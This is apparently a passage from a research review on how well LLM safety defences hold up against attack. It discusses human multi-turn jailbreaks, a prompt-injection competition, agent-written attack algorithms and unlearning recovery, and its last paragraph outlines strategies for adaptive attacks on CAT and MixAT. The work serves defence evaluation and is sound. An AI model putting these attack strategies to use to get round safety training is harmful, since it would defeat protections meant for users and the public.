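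People can adapt an attack without an algorithm. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports on an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants attempted prompt injection. This means planting text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent does something its user never asked for. Together the participants beat every challenge, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the subset it was given.

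These figures don't show that a typical person beats the algorithm, because hundreds of people had more chances to find a working idea than one algorithm did. The collective result matters more to a developer, though, because one person who finds a working prompt can share it.

A test with human attackers is more relevant to embedding-trained defences. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window. One version used latent adversarial training and another used circuit breakers. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per request. Other people and a judge model checked the successes.

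On the three defended models with public weights, including the one with latent adversarial training, people broke between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points more of the test requests than six automated attacks combined. A successful attack on the model with latent adversarial training took 17.3 minutes on average, compared with 13.9 for circuit breakers, which is a modest delay for a determined attacker.

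The fourth model, Cygnet, was closed. Its developers had reported that every attack they tried failed, but the testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than the model with circuit breakers, but people broke it more often. Human attackers therefore reversed the ranking from automated text attacks, and an embedding attack that predicts the automated results would have predicted the wrong order.

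About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks needed more than one turn of conversation. A person can start with an innocent question and approach the harmful request gradually, so that no single message resembles those the model learned to refuse. CAT trains on single harmful requests. Latent attacks may reach some of the internal states that a long conversation produces, but this isn't guaranteed.

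Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing their human and automated results, because the setups differed. The automated attacks had only one turn, so the experiment can't separate the advantage of a longer conversation from the advantage of human ingenuity. Limiting the same testers to a single turn would have helped separate the two.

They found a similar gap for unlearning. On 43 open-ended biosecurity questions, people recovered answers to 11 more questions (25.6 percentage points) from an unlearned model than all six automated attacks combined. This took 240 hours of work. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity, so specialists might have recovered more.

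### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Automated attacks have improved since these comparisons with people. *Claudini* used AI agents to develop attack algorithms, mostly by recombining parts of published ones, and also tested these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore prompt injections. In each of 50 tests, the model received a harmless user instruction and untrusted text containing the attack. The attack succeeded if the model wrote one particular word instead of following the instruction.

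The best new algorithm succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best earlier method succeeded in 41 (82%), even after automatic tuning. An evaluator who relied on that earlier method would have found nine instructions on which the model seemed safe, although the new algorithm broke all nine. The agents had developed the algorithms on other models and for a different task, so the improvement didn't depend on studying this defence.

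This result also qualifies the criticism of gradient methods, since the algorithms use gradients and still produce real tokens. But the task suits them because the attacker wanted one exact word, so a low token-forcing loss meant success. A jailbreak needs a long and useful answer, which the loss measures only indirectly. The attacks also required the model's weights, so they show that text can exploit a weakness in the defence, but not that someone without the weights could easily find that weakness.

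### Adaptive tests of embedding-trained defences

Few researchers have published adaptive tests of CAT, latent adversarial training or their 2026 successors. The human testers in Li and colleagues' study came closest, because they could change their approach after every answer, but they tested only one model trained with latent adversarial training.

Xhonneux and colleagues ran an attack with "adaptive" in its name, but they used the commands published by its developers, who had adapted it to other models. The attack succeeded on every request against the ordinary Phi-3-mini and on none against the versions trained with CAT and CAPO. It also failed on all 39 requests that they could evaluate on Zephyr trained with CAT. Because the attack was not adapted to CAT, its failure shows only that CAT stops this particular version.

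The evaluations of later methods have the same limitation. *MixAT* used a broader range of attacks than most but did not redesign them to exploit weaknesses specific to its method. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, at least one of the attacks succeeded on 7.5% of requests with MixAT, compared with 82.5% with CAT. Zhang and colleagues ran the same four standard tests, with the same implementations, on WARDEN and the methods it extends. That makes the comparison fair, but an adaptive attacker would change the implementation for each defence.

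An adaptive test of CAT could start with inputs its training leaves out, such as translations, paraphrases and multi-turn conversations. The attacker could also optimise for response openings unlike the harmful answers in the training data, or for a judge's score instead. For MixAT, the attacker would look for rewriting styles unlike the persuasion techniques in its training data. The attacker should also optimise against the defended model itself, because *MixAT* reports that attacks transfer less easily when adversarially trained models are involved.
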